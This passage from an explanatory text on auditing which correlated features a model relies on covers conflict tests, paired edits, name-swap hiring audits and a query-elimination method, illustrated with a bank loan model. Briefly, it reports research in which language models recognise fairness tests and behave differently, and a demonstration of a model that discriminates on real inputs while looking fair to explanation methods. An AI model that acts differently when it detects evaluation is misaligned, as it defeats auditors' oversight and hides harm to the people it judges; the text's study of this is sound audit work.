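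Kim and colleagues also criticize the way researchers score the test. The usual *shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias, 0.8, as a network with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers count. Standard convolutional networks, the most common type of image classifier before transformers, gave the shape in 4% of their unrestricted answers and the texture in 21%. When the scoring considered only preselected labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. By these averages, the shape bias is 0.16 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. It is better to report separately how often the answers match the shape, the texture and neither.

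Recent tests show that the feature a vision-language model relies on can depend on the input. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, which shows people the name of one color printed in another. When word and ink conflicted, the models tended to follow the word. But on more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, the model CLIP followed the word when text was prominent and the color when an icon or a strongly colored area was prominent. Vila and Monroy found a similar dependence on the input in people. Four students learned to find a hidden spot marked by both the geometry of a triangle and colored symbols around it, and all four then relied more on the symbols. In a second experiment with different coloring, people relied more on the geometry.

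An auditor can partly allow for this by also measuring how a model responds to each feature alone. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) used models' choices when they saw only text or only an image to predict their choices when the two conflicted. A weighted sum of the two separate preferences accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in a fourth. For at least two of the models, the better single preference alone accounted for much less (45% and 61%). Separate measurements therefore reduce the number of conflict tests an auditor needs, but some are still needed to set the weights.

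When the features are quantities, the conflict can be small. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) showed six models a marker on a ruled line along with a written statement of its position, and let the two disagree by 0.05 or 0.10. If an answer is a weighted average of the position in the image and the position in the text, the weight on the image is

$$w=\frac{\text{answer}-\text{text}}{\text{image}-\text{text}}$$

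For example, if the text points to 0.40, the marker is at 0.50 and the model answers 0.43, the weight on the image is 0.3. The models' average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. Part of this difference was reasonable, because some models read the ruler badly and should have given the image less weight. But given their error rates, the best weights would have ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, and the two models that read the ruler worst were also the furthest below their best weights. Residence and branch are yes-or-no features, so the loan auditor cannot make the conflict small.

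### How training history changes the result

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how strongly two features were correlated in training. They took photographs of ten kinds of object and laid one of ten textures over each. The texture matched the object with probability p, which they call *cue precision*. The texture reveals nothing about the object at p = 0.1, the rate expected by chance with ten textures, and is perfectly correlated with it at p = 1.

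In one experiment, they used seven existing ways of turning a picture into numbers, left these unchanged, and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers. The averages were:

| Cue precision in training | Correct on matched images | Mismatched: follows object | Mismatched: follows texture | Mismatched: follows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58% | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 84% | 51% | 18% | 31% |
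| 0.75 | 91% | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 11% | 86% | 3% |

The classifier that scored best on matched images followed the object least often in a conflict. Most of the change came between 0.75 and 1, so having mismatches in a quarter of the training images made a big difference, much as the few randomly placed coins did. Blurring or otherwise degrading the training images did not have the same effect as adding mismatches. Classifiers trained on degraded images with perfectly matched textures followed the object in only 6% of conflicts.

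Park and colleagues also ran element tests. When they removed the texture, the classifiers trained at p = 1 still recognized 36% of the objects, well above the 10% expected by chance. When the object and texture conflicted, the classifiers followed the object only 11% of the time. These classifiers had learned something about the objects, but the texture usually overrode it. An auditor who tested only with the texture removed would have overestimated how much the classifiers rely on the object when both features are present.

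They then trained whole networks, first at various levels of precision and then on images with perfectly matched textures. Before this second stage, networks that started at p = 0.1 followed the object in 31% of conflicts and the texture in 7%. After one pass through the matched images, they followed the object in 5% and the texture in 83%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture every time. If the bank fine-tuned its model on last year's perfectly matched applications, an earlier conflict test might no longer apply.

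### Whether known preferences can replace a test

Many networks rely on color rather than shape, or on texture rather than objects, so an auditor might be able to infer which feature a model uses from the features themselves, without running the test. There is reasonable evidence for this. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, the same ranking of features appeared in three very different kinds of network and in nearly all of the repeated runs. They suggest this happens because far more settings of a network's parameters use a simple feature, meaning one with a short description, than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses the simple feature. Wolnitza and Dellen's results fit this explanation. Their networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots alone and about 850 to learn the symbols alone, and when both were available they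 learned the dots.

Such preferences are legitimate prior evidence, and they may be the only evidence available to an auditor who has only a log. An auditor who can query the model can also use them to decide which features to test first.

It is hard to know which models are comparable, because models trained the same way can prefer different features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

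Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way the agents received color, as separate red, green and blue images. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green image. On a black background, a green line would look the same as the yellow one to an agent that used the green image, but an agent that used the red image would not see the green line and could only go for the gem. Which image an agent used was arbitrary. The supposed preference for color over shape was therefore partly a preference for one color channel, which the original test was not designed to detect. The channel didn't explain everything, since agents' choices between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line.

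Studies of preferences can also miss rare exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to find a white line, and only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with ten runs would miss an exception that rare 98% of the time, and would miss a behavior that occurs in one run in 20 about 60% of the time. An auditor who relied on the general pattern would be right about almost all such agents but wrong about that one, and couldn't know that it was different.

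Differences between architectures and training histories make it harder still to find comparable models. Park and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits with perfectly matched textures. When the two features conflicted, a convolutional network followed the digit 3% of the time, while a network using attention, the mechanism behind transformers, followed it 48% of the time. The vision-language models in the ruler experiment gave the image anything from almost no weight to about half. Outside auditors often know little about how such models were trained. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) report in *Focused and distributed* that pigeons also differ, with some concentrating on one feature when they learn categories and others spreading their attention over several.

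A few tests can also outweigh a strong prior. Suppose that nine in ten comparable models rely on color and the rest on shape, and that a model of either kind follows its own feature in 90% of conflict tests. An answer that follows shape is nine times as probable from a shape model as from a color model, so one such answer reduces the odds from nine to one for color to even. Two more make the odds 81 to one for shape, if errors in different tests are independent. An auditor who can submit three queries therefore has little reason to rely on the prior.

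The tendency of models to rely on simpler features doesn't help identify which feature the loan model uses. Residence and branch are both single yes-or-no columns, so neither has a shorter description or is easier to learn.

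## When changing one feature alone is a fair test

An auditor with query access can invent mismatched applicants, but they may differ from real applicants in other ways too. A *paired edit* starts from a real application and changes only the feature in question. The auditor submits both versions and compares the decisions. If the edit changed nothing else in the model's input, any difference between the decisions must come from the edited feature. This condition is easy to meet for some features and impossible for others.

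### Four versions of one application

A bank refuses an applicant who lives in district 7 and applied at branch 7. The auditor submits the application unchanged, then with only the home district changed, then with only the branch changed, and finally with both changed.

| Model | Original | Residence changed | Branch changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-reader | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
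| B-reader | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |
| AND | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| OR | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Refuses for another reason | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each of the four loan models produces a different row. Under AND, changing either feature is enough to get the application approved, but under OR both must change. The last row belongs to a model with more inputs that refused this person for another reason, such as a low income. An auditor who changed only one feature at a time could not tell this model from OR, and might conclude that an OR model uses neither residence nor branch. For an approved applicant at (0, 0), a single change has an effect under OR but not under AND. If one edit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

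The fourth version is also useful when the model returns a score. Suppose an applicant's risk score is 0.9. It falls to 0.7 when the auditor changes only the residence, to 0.6 when the auditor changes only the branch, and to 0.1 when the auditor changes both. The separate changes lower the score by 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5, but changing both lowers it by 0.8. The remaining 0.3 comes from the combination, and there is no good reason to credit it to either feature.

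*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) formalizes this test. Two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest form a pair, and the pair is *responsive* if the model's predictions for them differ. A model's *feature sensitivity* is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive. The paper proves that queries can determine this sensitivity, because two models that agree on every input must have the same sensitivity. "Every input" has to include mismatched inputs, because changing residence alone always turns a matched input into a mismatched one, so matched inputs alone contain no pairs.

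The simplest procedure is to draw pairs at random and look for a responsive one. If at least 1% of pairs are responsive, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. (Better ways of choosing edits can reduce this number.)

If the model's output is partly random, the auditor also has to submit each version several times. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge applicants and patients whose profiles differed only in the name. When they repeated identical requests, one model returned the same score only 35% of the time. Auditors can also easily misjudge whether a difference exceeds this noise. An early draft of the paper compared the range of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two repeats, and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But with normally distributed noise, the average range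 of six draws is 2.25 times the average difference between two, even if the model treats all six groups alike.

### Conditions and checks

A paired edit needs to meet four conditions before the auditor can attribute its effect to the feature.

| Condition | A failure in the loan case | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the intended feature | The form names branch 3 but still carries the ID of an officer at branch 7 | Confirm what the model receives, or have people identify the feature |
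| It changes nothing else the model can read | The new address is also in a richer neighborhood | Placebo edits, and a second way of making the same edit |
| The model could meet the edited input, or its makers built it to handle such inputs | The software refuses any form on which district and branch disagree | Measure how unusual the input is, and try other inputs that are equally odd |
| The conclusion stays within the range tested | Every edited applicant had a low income | Repeat the edit at other incomes |

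A *placebo edit* is the same kind of edit as the one being tested, but it should have no effect. For example, the auditor might replace an address in district 7 with another address in district 7. If the decision changes, the model is using something more specific than the district, and an edit that moves people between districts probably changes that too. The opposite check is to add an effect of known size to the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Without this second check, an auditor who finds no effect can't tell whether the model ignores the feature or the test is too weak.

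Making the same edit in several ways also helps. The auditor could change residence by entering a new address and, if the software allows it, by altering the district code alone. If the results disagree, at least one method changes something besides residence. Agreement is less informative, because the methods may share a side effect.

Every mismatched application is unusual, since the log contains none, but the auditor can avoid making it more unusual than necessary. If branch 3 only handles business loans, a student loan application there is unusual for a second reason, so another branch would be a better choice. A simple way to check how unusual an edited application is would be to count the logged applications at the new branch that resemble it in everything except residence. For photographs or text, an auditor might train a classifier to tell edited inputs from real ones and see how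 well it does.

The mismatch itself can also affect the decision. A validation rule that refuses every form with conflicting fields would give the same results as OR in the table above. To tell the two apart, the auditor could submit an application from a resident of district 4 who applied at branch 9. Neither field is 7, so OR would approve the application, while the validation rule would refuse it.

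### Metadata that the auditor can edit exactly

Labels attached to a text are among the easiest features to edit, because an auditor can move them without changing the rest of the text. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, did this with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned three language models on 8,000 questions that test everyday knowledge. In training, the right option always had the tag "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong option had "(Reward: 0)". A model could therefore get every answer right either by solving the question or by choosing the option tagged "(Reward: 5)".

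At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high tag to a random wrong option and kept the question, the options and the correct answer the same. The models chose the tagged wrong option on 97–100% of questions. Without tags, the same models answered 72–78% of questions correctly. If the tags had no influence and errors at that rate were spread evenly over the four wrong options, the models would have chosen the tagged one on only about 6% of questions.

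An auditor who ran only an element test, removing the tags, would have missed this. With the tags removed, the models' accuracy was within 2 to 8 percentage points of that of models trained without tags, so the models seemed to be solving the questions.

Removing the tags also differs from making them uninformative. When Jia and Wu put "(Reward: 5)" on every option, two of the models still got 80% and 74% of the answers right, but the third, Gemma, fell to 37%. Evidently the tags disrupted Gemma even when they didn't single out an option. An auditor who made only one of these edits would have had an incomplete picture of Gemma.

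The size of the effect also depended on the tag's wording. A model trained with the word "Reward" followed the misplaced tag 97% of the time when the test used that word, 81% when it used the nonsense word "Florp", 55% with "Temperature" and 23% with "Cost". The finding of near-total reliance therefore applies only to the tags that produced it. An auditor who tested only "Cost" would have found a modest effect and might have considered the model fairly safe.

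The high tag never appeared with a wrong option in training, so these test inputs were absent from the models' training data, just as mismatched applicants are absent from the bank model's. They are still reasonable tests, because real quality scores are sometimes wrong. But Jia and Wu used synthetic tags and do not claim that the same change occurs in deployment. The bank's branch field is as easy to edit as the tag if it is a separate column and the software computes nothing else from it.

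### Edited photographs

A photograph has no separate field for its background, so an editor has to alter pixels and then check what else changed. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, edited and checked photographs this way from four collections that researchers use to measure gender bias in vision-language models. The women and men in these photographs appear with different objects and in different places, and a small network given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71–81% of the time. A model that seems to respond to gender may therefore be responding to the surroundings.

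Hirota and colleagues shifted the colors, changed the brightness, blacked out 10–30% of the objects or blurred the background. They avoided generative image editors, which have biases and often change several things at once. To check the edits, they asked people to identify the gender of the person in each of 200 strongly edited pictures. The answers agreed with the original labels 99.5–100% of the time.

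For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between men and women in how often the model said yes to questions such as whether the person would be suited to teaching. A weak blur of the background raised LLaVA-OneVision's gap from 1.13 to 3.01 percentage points on one of the collections. This 166% increase is large partly because the original gap was so small. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the same model's score by 20% on average.

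Brightness was close to a placebo. In three of the four collections it hardly predicted gender, and changing it altered the question-answering models' scores by less than 10%. In the fourth, it predicted gender 60% of the time, and a strong change in brightness altered the score of one version of CLIP by 13%. An edit that works as a placebo on one data set may therefore not work as one on another.

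The brightness results make it unlikely that just any edit would disturb the scores. They are weaker evidence about the black boxes and the blur, which leave visible marks that a change in brightness does not. A black box of the same size over an empty wall would be a closer placebo for a blacked-out object. Blurring the background also blurs any objects in it, so that edit overlaps with blacking out objects. The human check covered only gender, the feature that was supposed to stay the same. It is good evidence that gender remained visible to people, but it can't rule out other changes that affect a model.

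Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often measure responses to the surroundings rather than gender bias. Their edits show that the surroundings affect the score. To measure how much gender itself contributes, they would have had to change the person's apparent gender and keep the surroundings the same. That edit is much harder without a generative model.

### Names in hiring audits

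Researchers who study discrimination in hiring often change only the name on a résumé. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces this design to a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which fictitious résumés received callbacks at substantially different rates depending on whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Although a name is easy to replace, it usually conveys more than one attribute.

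Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such an audit on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, and the two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, advanced candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. The newer models either had no clear gap or favored Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points.

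The name affected decisions more often than the average gap indicates, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. GPT-3.5 Turbo made different decisions about the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It advanced only the candidate with the White-coded name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-coded name in 443. Yadav and colleagues would call these 1,396 pairs responsive. Some of the differences may have come from the particular names rather than the race they suggest. Testing pairs of two White-coded names would show how often changing the name alters the decision when the suggested race stays the same.

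Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, planned for this problem. They asked seven language models to choose among fictitious doctors and used several names for each combination of gender and ethnicity to test whether the particular name had an effect. They also varied ratings, fees and other attributes independently of the names and of each other. Female names raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points. Yet the models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave, so asking for their reasons would not have replaced changing the names.

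#### What else a name conveys

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they associated with each of the 30 names in their benchmark. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for White-coded names. They assumed people with Hispanic-coded names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings. Replacing a White-coded name with a Hispanic-coded one therefore changes both perceived ethnicity and perceived origin, and no statistical adjustment to these results can separate them.

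Even how easy a name is to pronounce may affect its score. Where Morla and colleagues found a consistent effect in hiring, White male names received the lowest scores. The volunteers also found these names harder to pronounce than those of all but one of the other five groups. When the researchers left out names with the surname Schroeder, the direction of the effect stayed the same in three of four cases. They consider this only weak evidence against pronunciation as the explanation.

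Choosing Black-coded names that suggest higher status, so that names match on status, can weaken the signal of race and make the measured gap too small. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites work by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis in which names common among highly educated mothers signaled race less strongly. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites his finding that adding a typically Black surname to a Black first name raises the share of people who perceive the name as Black from 75% to 82.5%. If the other 17.5% treated the applicant as White, the gap measured with full names would still be only 82.5% of the true gap.

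Researchers can also edit something narrower than a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test on anonymized résumés that differed from a neutral version only in the line listing the applicant's languages. None of the 98 jobs explicitly required a language, yet outcomes differed between language groups, and the résumé with the Chinese-associated language did best with all four models. This edit avoids hobbies and volunteer work that might suggest other skills, but a language is itself a skill, and an employer could reasonably value some languages more than others.

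#### Different signals of the same group

A result is easier to attribute to race if several ways of signaling race produce it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different signals produce the same result, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. For eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group fared better. An audit using only one signal would have contradicted the result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

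Names from three lists produced nearly identical results, with correlations of about 0.99. An auditor who tried only these lists would have had good reason to trust the result, but would have missed that the other signals disagreed with it. The checks need to use different kinds of signals, such as names and dialect.

The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race. One of them, OLMo-2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the wording. Sentence length and word complexity predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and translating a request into another dialect changes both.

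For names, the results seem to conflict with those of Morla and colleagues, whose models identified the intended race of every name. In the advice requests, GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black from 9–36% of Black-coded names, depending on the list, and LLaMA-3.1 from 5–11%. But Morla and colleagues showed full names on their own, whereas Tonneau and colleagues put first names inside a request and allowed the answer "unknown". A check on whether a model recognizes the intended feature should therefore use the same prompts as the audit.

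#### When the model recognizes the test

A model can also behave differently when an edited input is obviously part of a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In one setup, they gave a model the same application under four names and asked it to rank the candidates, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time. They also tied all candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models are especially careful about race. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

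To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the quality of the applications and balanced the names across quality levels. The models then volunteered that they were seeing a bias test only 2% of the time. Asking a model what a request is for is therefore a practical way to measure how artificial an edited input looks, but the answer depends on how the question is asked. When given a multiple-choice question, the models identified 70% of the disguised requests as fairness tests, but also 74% of requests that contained no demographic comparison.

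None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings to test how large a disparity the audit could detect. The audit estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The audit is therefore good evidence against large effects in triage rankings but provides little evidence about small ones.

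They also caught an error in one of their checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to shift the gap between Black and White names by 0.32 points, but in that part of the data the two groups belonged to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift was 0.01. Comparing two versions of the same application guards against this error, as long as the auditor does not later drop one of them.

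### Features tied by definition

The bank's software links residence to branch, and the bank could change that software. Other features are linked by what they mean. For example, a person's age on a given date can't change while their date of birth stays the same. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. Changing only the third input produces a record in which it no longer equals that product, and the model has never seen such a record in training.

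If we ignore months, age is the current year minus the birth year, so a consistent edit must change at least two of the three. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum with weight a on age, b on birth year and t on the current year. Making an applicant one year older on the same date changes the score by a − b. Moving the application one year later with the same birth year changes it by a + t. The remaining option, moving both the application and the birth year one year later, changes it by b + t, which is the second result minus the first. Consistent edits therefore give only two independent numbers for three weights. More queries of this kind will not separate the weights, just as more matched applications did not fill the empty cells in the loan log.

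To test whether the model disadvantages older applicants, the auditor does not need separate weights for age and birth year. The right edit changes both together, because older applicants differ from younger ones in both. The auditor can then report the model's reliance on age as a single feature stored in two columns, since dividing that reliance between the columns would have no meaning for any applicant.

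Which of the two columns the model uses can matter to the bank's engineers. Suppose the database stores a customer's age when they open an account and never updates it. Ten years later, the two columns disagree. Editing one column is then a fair test of how the model handles a kind of faulty record that really occurs. It is worth checking whether the tie holds between the facts or only between the fields that record them before ruling out an edit as impossible.

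### What outputs on impossible inputs can answer

The main objection to all such edits, also raised in the dispute over interventional Shapley values, is that a model's output on inputs that never occur is irrelevant to how it treats real ones. Kumar and colleagues make this objection and describe a demonstration by Dylan Slack and colleagues. In it, a model discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the unrealistic ones that a common explanation method generates, so the explanations make it look fair. Such a model would mislead an auditor whose edited inputs were easy to distinguish from real ones.

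If changing the branch alone turns a refusal into an approval, the function the bank runs depends on the branch, however strange the edited application is. This conclusion doesn't rely on any assumption about how the model learned or how applications arise. It is narrower than it may seem, though. Neural networks trained on the same data can give very different outputs on inputs unlike that data, so the result may be an accident of one training run. The auditor can say that this model responds to the branch on these inputs, but should be more cautious about saying that it learned to treat the branch as a sign of risk.

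Both sides are right about some audit questions. Someone who cares only about applicants like those in the log learns nothing from the edit. But once the bank plans to close branch 7, the edited application resembles ones the bank will soon receive.

| Audit question | What would answer it | Role of inputs that do not occur now |
|---|---|---|
| Whom has the bank refused? | The log | None |
| What will happen to branch 7's customers when it closes? | Changing the branch alone | Essential, because they are about to occur |
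| Does the model's output depend on the residence column at all? | Any edit to residence alone that changes the output | One response is enough for a yes, but finding none covers only the range tested |
| What could this applicant do to get approved? | Edits that the applicant could carry out | None, unless the applicant could bring them about |
| Does the model treat older applicants worse? | Changing age and birth year together | None |
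| Does the model treat applicants differently by race? | Several different signals of race, with placebos | Best avoided, since the model may react to the oddness |

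## Choosing interventions and knowing when to stop

An auditor who can make fair edits still has to decide which ones to submit and how many are enough. Two perfectly correlated yes-or-no features leave only two combinations unobserved, but twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. One solution is to list the models that could have produced the log, then narrow the list by submitting only edits on which those models disagree.

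### Elimination among candidates

Khanzadeh and colleagues call their version *Interventional Separation Selection* (ISS). The auditor first decides which edits to permit, gives each a cost, and sets a maximum cost per edit, called the *radius*. In the simplest case, every changed field costs 1. The auditor then follows these steps:

1. List the candidates, meaning all the models that fit the log.
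2. Find the cheapest permitted edit on which at least two candidates predict different outputs.
3. Submit that edit to the real model.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no permitted edit within the radius separates the remaining candidates.

If the real model was on the original list, every candidate that survives the loop gives the same output as the real model on every permitted edit within the radius, including edits the auditor never submitted. Step 4 never removes the real model, because it always matches its own outputs. When the loop stops, all the survivors give the same outputs on these edits, and the real model is one of them.

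The auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is the real model. No log could support such a certificate, because the error of any auditor who only observes has a lower bound. Any edit that separates two candidates in step 2 preserves the guarantee, though the audit may take more resources if the auditor doesn't choose the least resource-intensive one.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating edit exists below a given cost is NP-complete, so no known algorithm finds the lowest-cost edit quickly in all large cases. If each edit may change only a few fields, however, a computer can check every permitted edit.

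### The loan models in two queries

Suppose a refused applicant lives in district 7 and applied at branch 7, and the radius is 2. The auditor may change the branch, the residence or both. Changing both gives an applicant at (0, 0), whom all four candidates approve, so that edit can't distinguish between them. The other two edits each move the applicant a distance of 1, and the auditor can start with either.

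| Branch changed | Candidates left | Residence changed | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | A-reader, OR | approve | A-reader |
| refuse | A-reader, OR | refuse | OR |
| approve | B-reader, AND | refuse | B-reader |
| approve | B-reader, AND | approve | AND |

Two queries are always enough, but sometimes the auditor can stop after one. Suppose the bank is about to close branch 7 and the auditor permits only changes of branch. If the model still refuses the applicant after the first edit, the A-reader and OR both remain possible, and no permitted edit can distinguish them. The auditor can stop there, knowing that the closure won't help this applicant but not which of the two models the bank uses.

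### How few queries can be enough

No other choice of edits could guarantee an answer in fewer than two queries. With k yes-or-no queries, there are at most 2^k sequences of answers. If two candidates that differ on some permitted edit produced the same sequence, the auditor would report the same thing about both and be wrong about one. So if permitted edits can separate the candidates into C groups, the worst case takes at least log₂ C queries, rounded up. The loan models fall into four groups, so the minimum is two queries.

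An auditor can reach this minimum only if each query splits the remaining candidates about evenly. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) analyzed the rule of always choosing the most even split available and found geometric conditions under which it needs at most a constant multiple of log N queries for N candidates. However, an even split may not exist. Suppose a bank has 100 branches and its model treats exactly one of them differently. If each query tests one branch, finding that a branch is treated like the others eliminates only that branch, so the auditor may need 99 queries, although log₂ 100 is less than 7.

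If the model's output is partly random, one atypical answer could eliminate the correct candidate. The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. Let α be the chance of an atypical answer, n₀ the number of queries needed without noise, and δ the acceptable risk of error. By Nowak's bound, ln(n₀/δ)/(½ − α)² repeats of each query are enough. With n₀ = 2, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 24 repeats, though an exact calculation shows that five are enough. Nowak also gives a more efficient method that lowers the weight of candidates that predicted wrongly instead of discarding them.

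Both methods require the repeats to be independent and the typical answer to occur more than half the time. If the bank's model rejects mismatched applicants exactly half the time, none of the four candidates describes it, and repeating the query won't produce a meaningful majority.

### Digits whose color tracks their size

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on the colored-digit task. Each image contains three handwritten digits, and one of them, the pointer, determines which of the other two the network should classify as large (5 or more) or small. The network should classify the left digit if the pointer is small and the right digit if the pointer is large. In the images the auditor sees, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish.

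Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of single-digit edits. This error fell to 3% when one training digit in ten had a random hue, but only to 13% when one in a hundred did. The number of random-hue digits seems to matter more than their share. About 900 of them gave an error of 16% in a set of 3,000 images and 18% in a set of 30,000.

For the audit, the researchers built 18 networks with a simpler structure. A separate subnetwork reads each digit and returns a single number, its *percept*, and a router uses the pointer's percept to decide whether to pass on the left or the right percept. The auditor knew this structure but not how each percept depended on shape and hue. Nine networks learned the task with hue matching size 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. Six learned a known mixture of shape and hue, so the researchers could compare the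 audit's findings with the right answer. The remaining three had a hidden second route, described below.

The auditor could recolor a digit, with a penalty equal to the change in hue on a scale from 0 to 1, or swap it for a digit of the other size, with a penalty of 1. The networks output probabilities, so ISS stopped when the remaining candidates differed by at most 0.05 on every permitted edit.

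Across the 15 networks without the second route, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image at a radius of 0.5. The table compares ISS with two alternatives that use the same stopping condition. One picks randomly from the edits on which candidates disagree, and the other from all permitted edits. The last two rows give the number of changes needed in a simplified version with pure red and green ink.

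| Task and radius | Permitted edits | Edits used by ISS | Cost of ISS | Cost, random disagreeing edits | Cost, any random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous hue, 0.5 | 212 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| Continuous hue, 1 | 757 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 333 |
| Red or green, 2 | 21 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 |
| Red or green, six digits, 3 | 298 | 11.7 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 518 |

Most of the saving comes from skipping edits on which the candidates already agree. Choosing the cheapest of the remaining edits saves much less.

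In the red-and-green version, a percept can depend on shape alone, color alone, both together (AND) or either one (OR), as with the four loan models. Three digits give 4³ = 64 candidates, so the worst case requires at least six queries. ISS never needed more than six at a radius of 2.

The researchers checked every certificate by running all the permitted edits on the network. With continuous hues, every certificate was correct in the 1,728 runs where the candidates included the real description. For about 4% of the images, the candidates did not include it, because the auditor had estimated the limits on the percepts from other digits and set them too narrowly. For these images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

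### When the real model is not on the list

In the loan case, a wrong list can produce a wrong certificate. Suppose the bank's model refused our applicant only because of a low income, and the auditor has listed only the four models. Changing one field at a time gives the same results for this model as for OR, so the auditor certifies OR. Changing both fields would expose the mistake, but ISS never submits that edit because all four candidates give the same output for it.

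The three networks with the second route, which Khanzadeh and colleagues call *bypass* networks, fail in the same way. Their router reads the pointer through a separate subnetwork and ignores the pointer's percept. When the auditor edited only the images, every certificate was correct, because the candidates could still describe how the output depended on hue. When the auditor could also set the percept directly, every candidate predicted that doing so could redirect the router, but it had no effect. At a radius of 1, 97% of these runs ended in a wrong certificate, and nothing in the procedure signaled a problem.

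In one run of the red-and-green version, an error in the assumed structure led to a false finding about the left digit. To learn about that digit, ISS flipped the pointer's percept, which should have made the router select it. The output did not change, so ISS eliminated the correct description of the digit.

The remedy is *validation*. After ISS stops, the auditor submits randomly chosen, untried permitted edits and compares the outputs with the survivors' predictions. If there is no noise, a single contradiction refutes the whole list. Twenty such edits refuted 69% of the wrong certificates at a radius of 1.

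If the survivors are wrong on a share ρ of the permitted edits, k random edits all miss the error with probability (1 − ρ)^k, which is at most e^(−ρk). To catch the error with probability 1 − β, it is therefore enough to have

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

To have a 95% chance of catching an error, an auditor needs about 30 queries if the error affects 10% of the edits and about 300 if it affects 1%. If all the wrong certificates for the bypass networks had been wrong on the same share of edits, a catch rate of 69% would imply a share of about 5.7%, and about 53 queries would have caught 95% of them. In the loan example, only one permitted edit remains untried, so one validation query exposes the error.

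Validation cannot confirm a certificate. Even after 20 edits without a contradiction, the surviving models could still be wrong on up to about 14% of the permitted edits, at 95% confidence. A contradiction shows that a model is missing from the list, but not which one.

An auditor could instead choose edits at random from the start. This exposed the wrong list in 97% of runs on bypass networks at a radius of 1, but when the list was right, it used an average of 969 units of budget per image, compared with 20 for ISS. It is usually better to run ISS first and then use a separate budget for validation.

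### Testing for sensitivity to one feature

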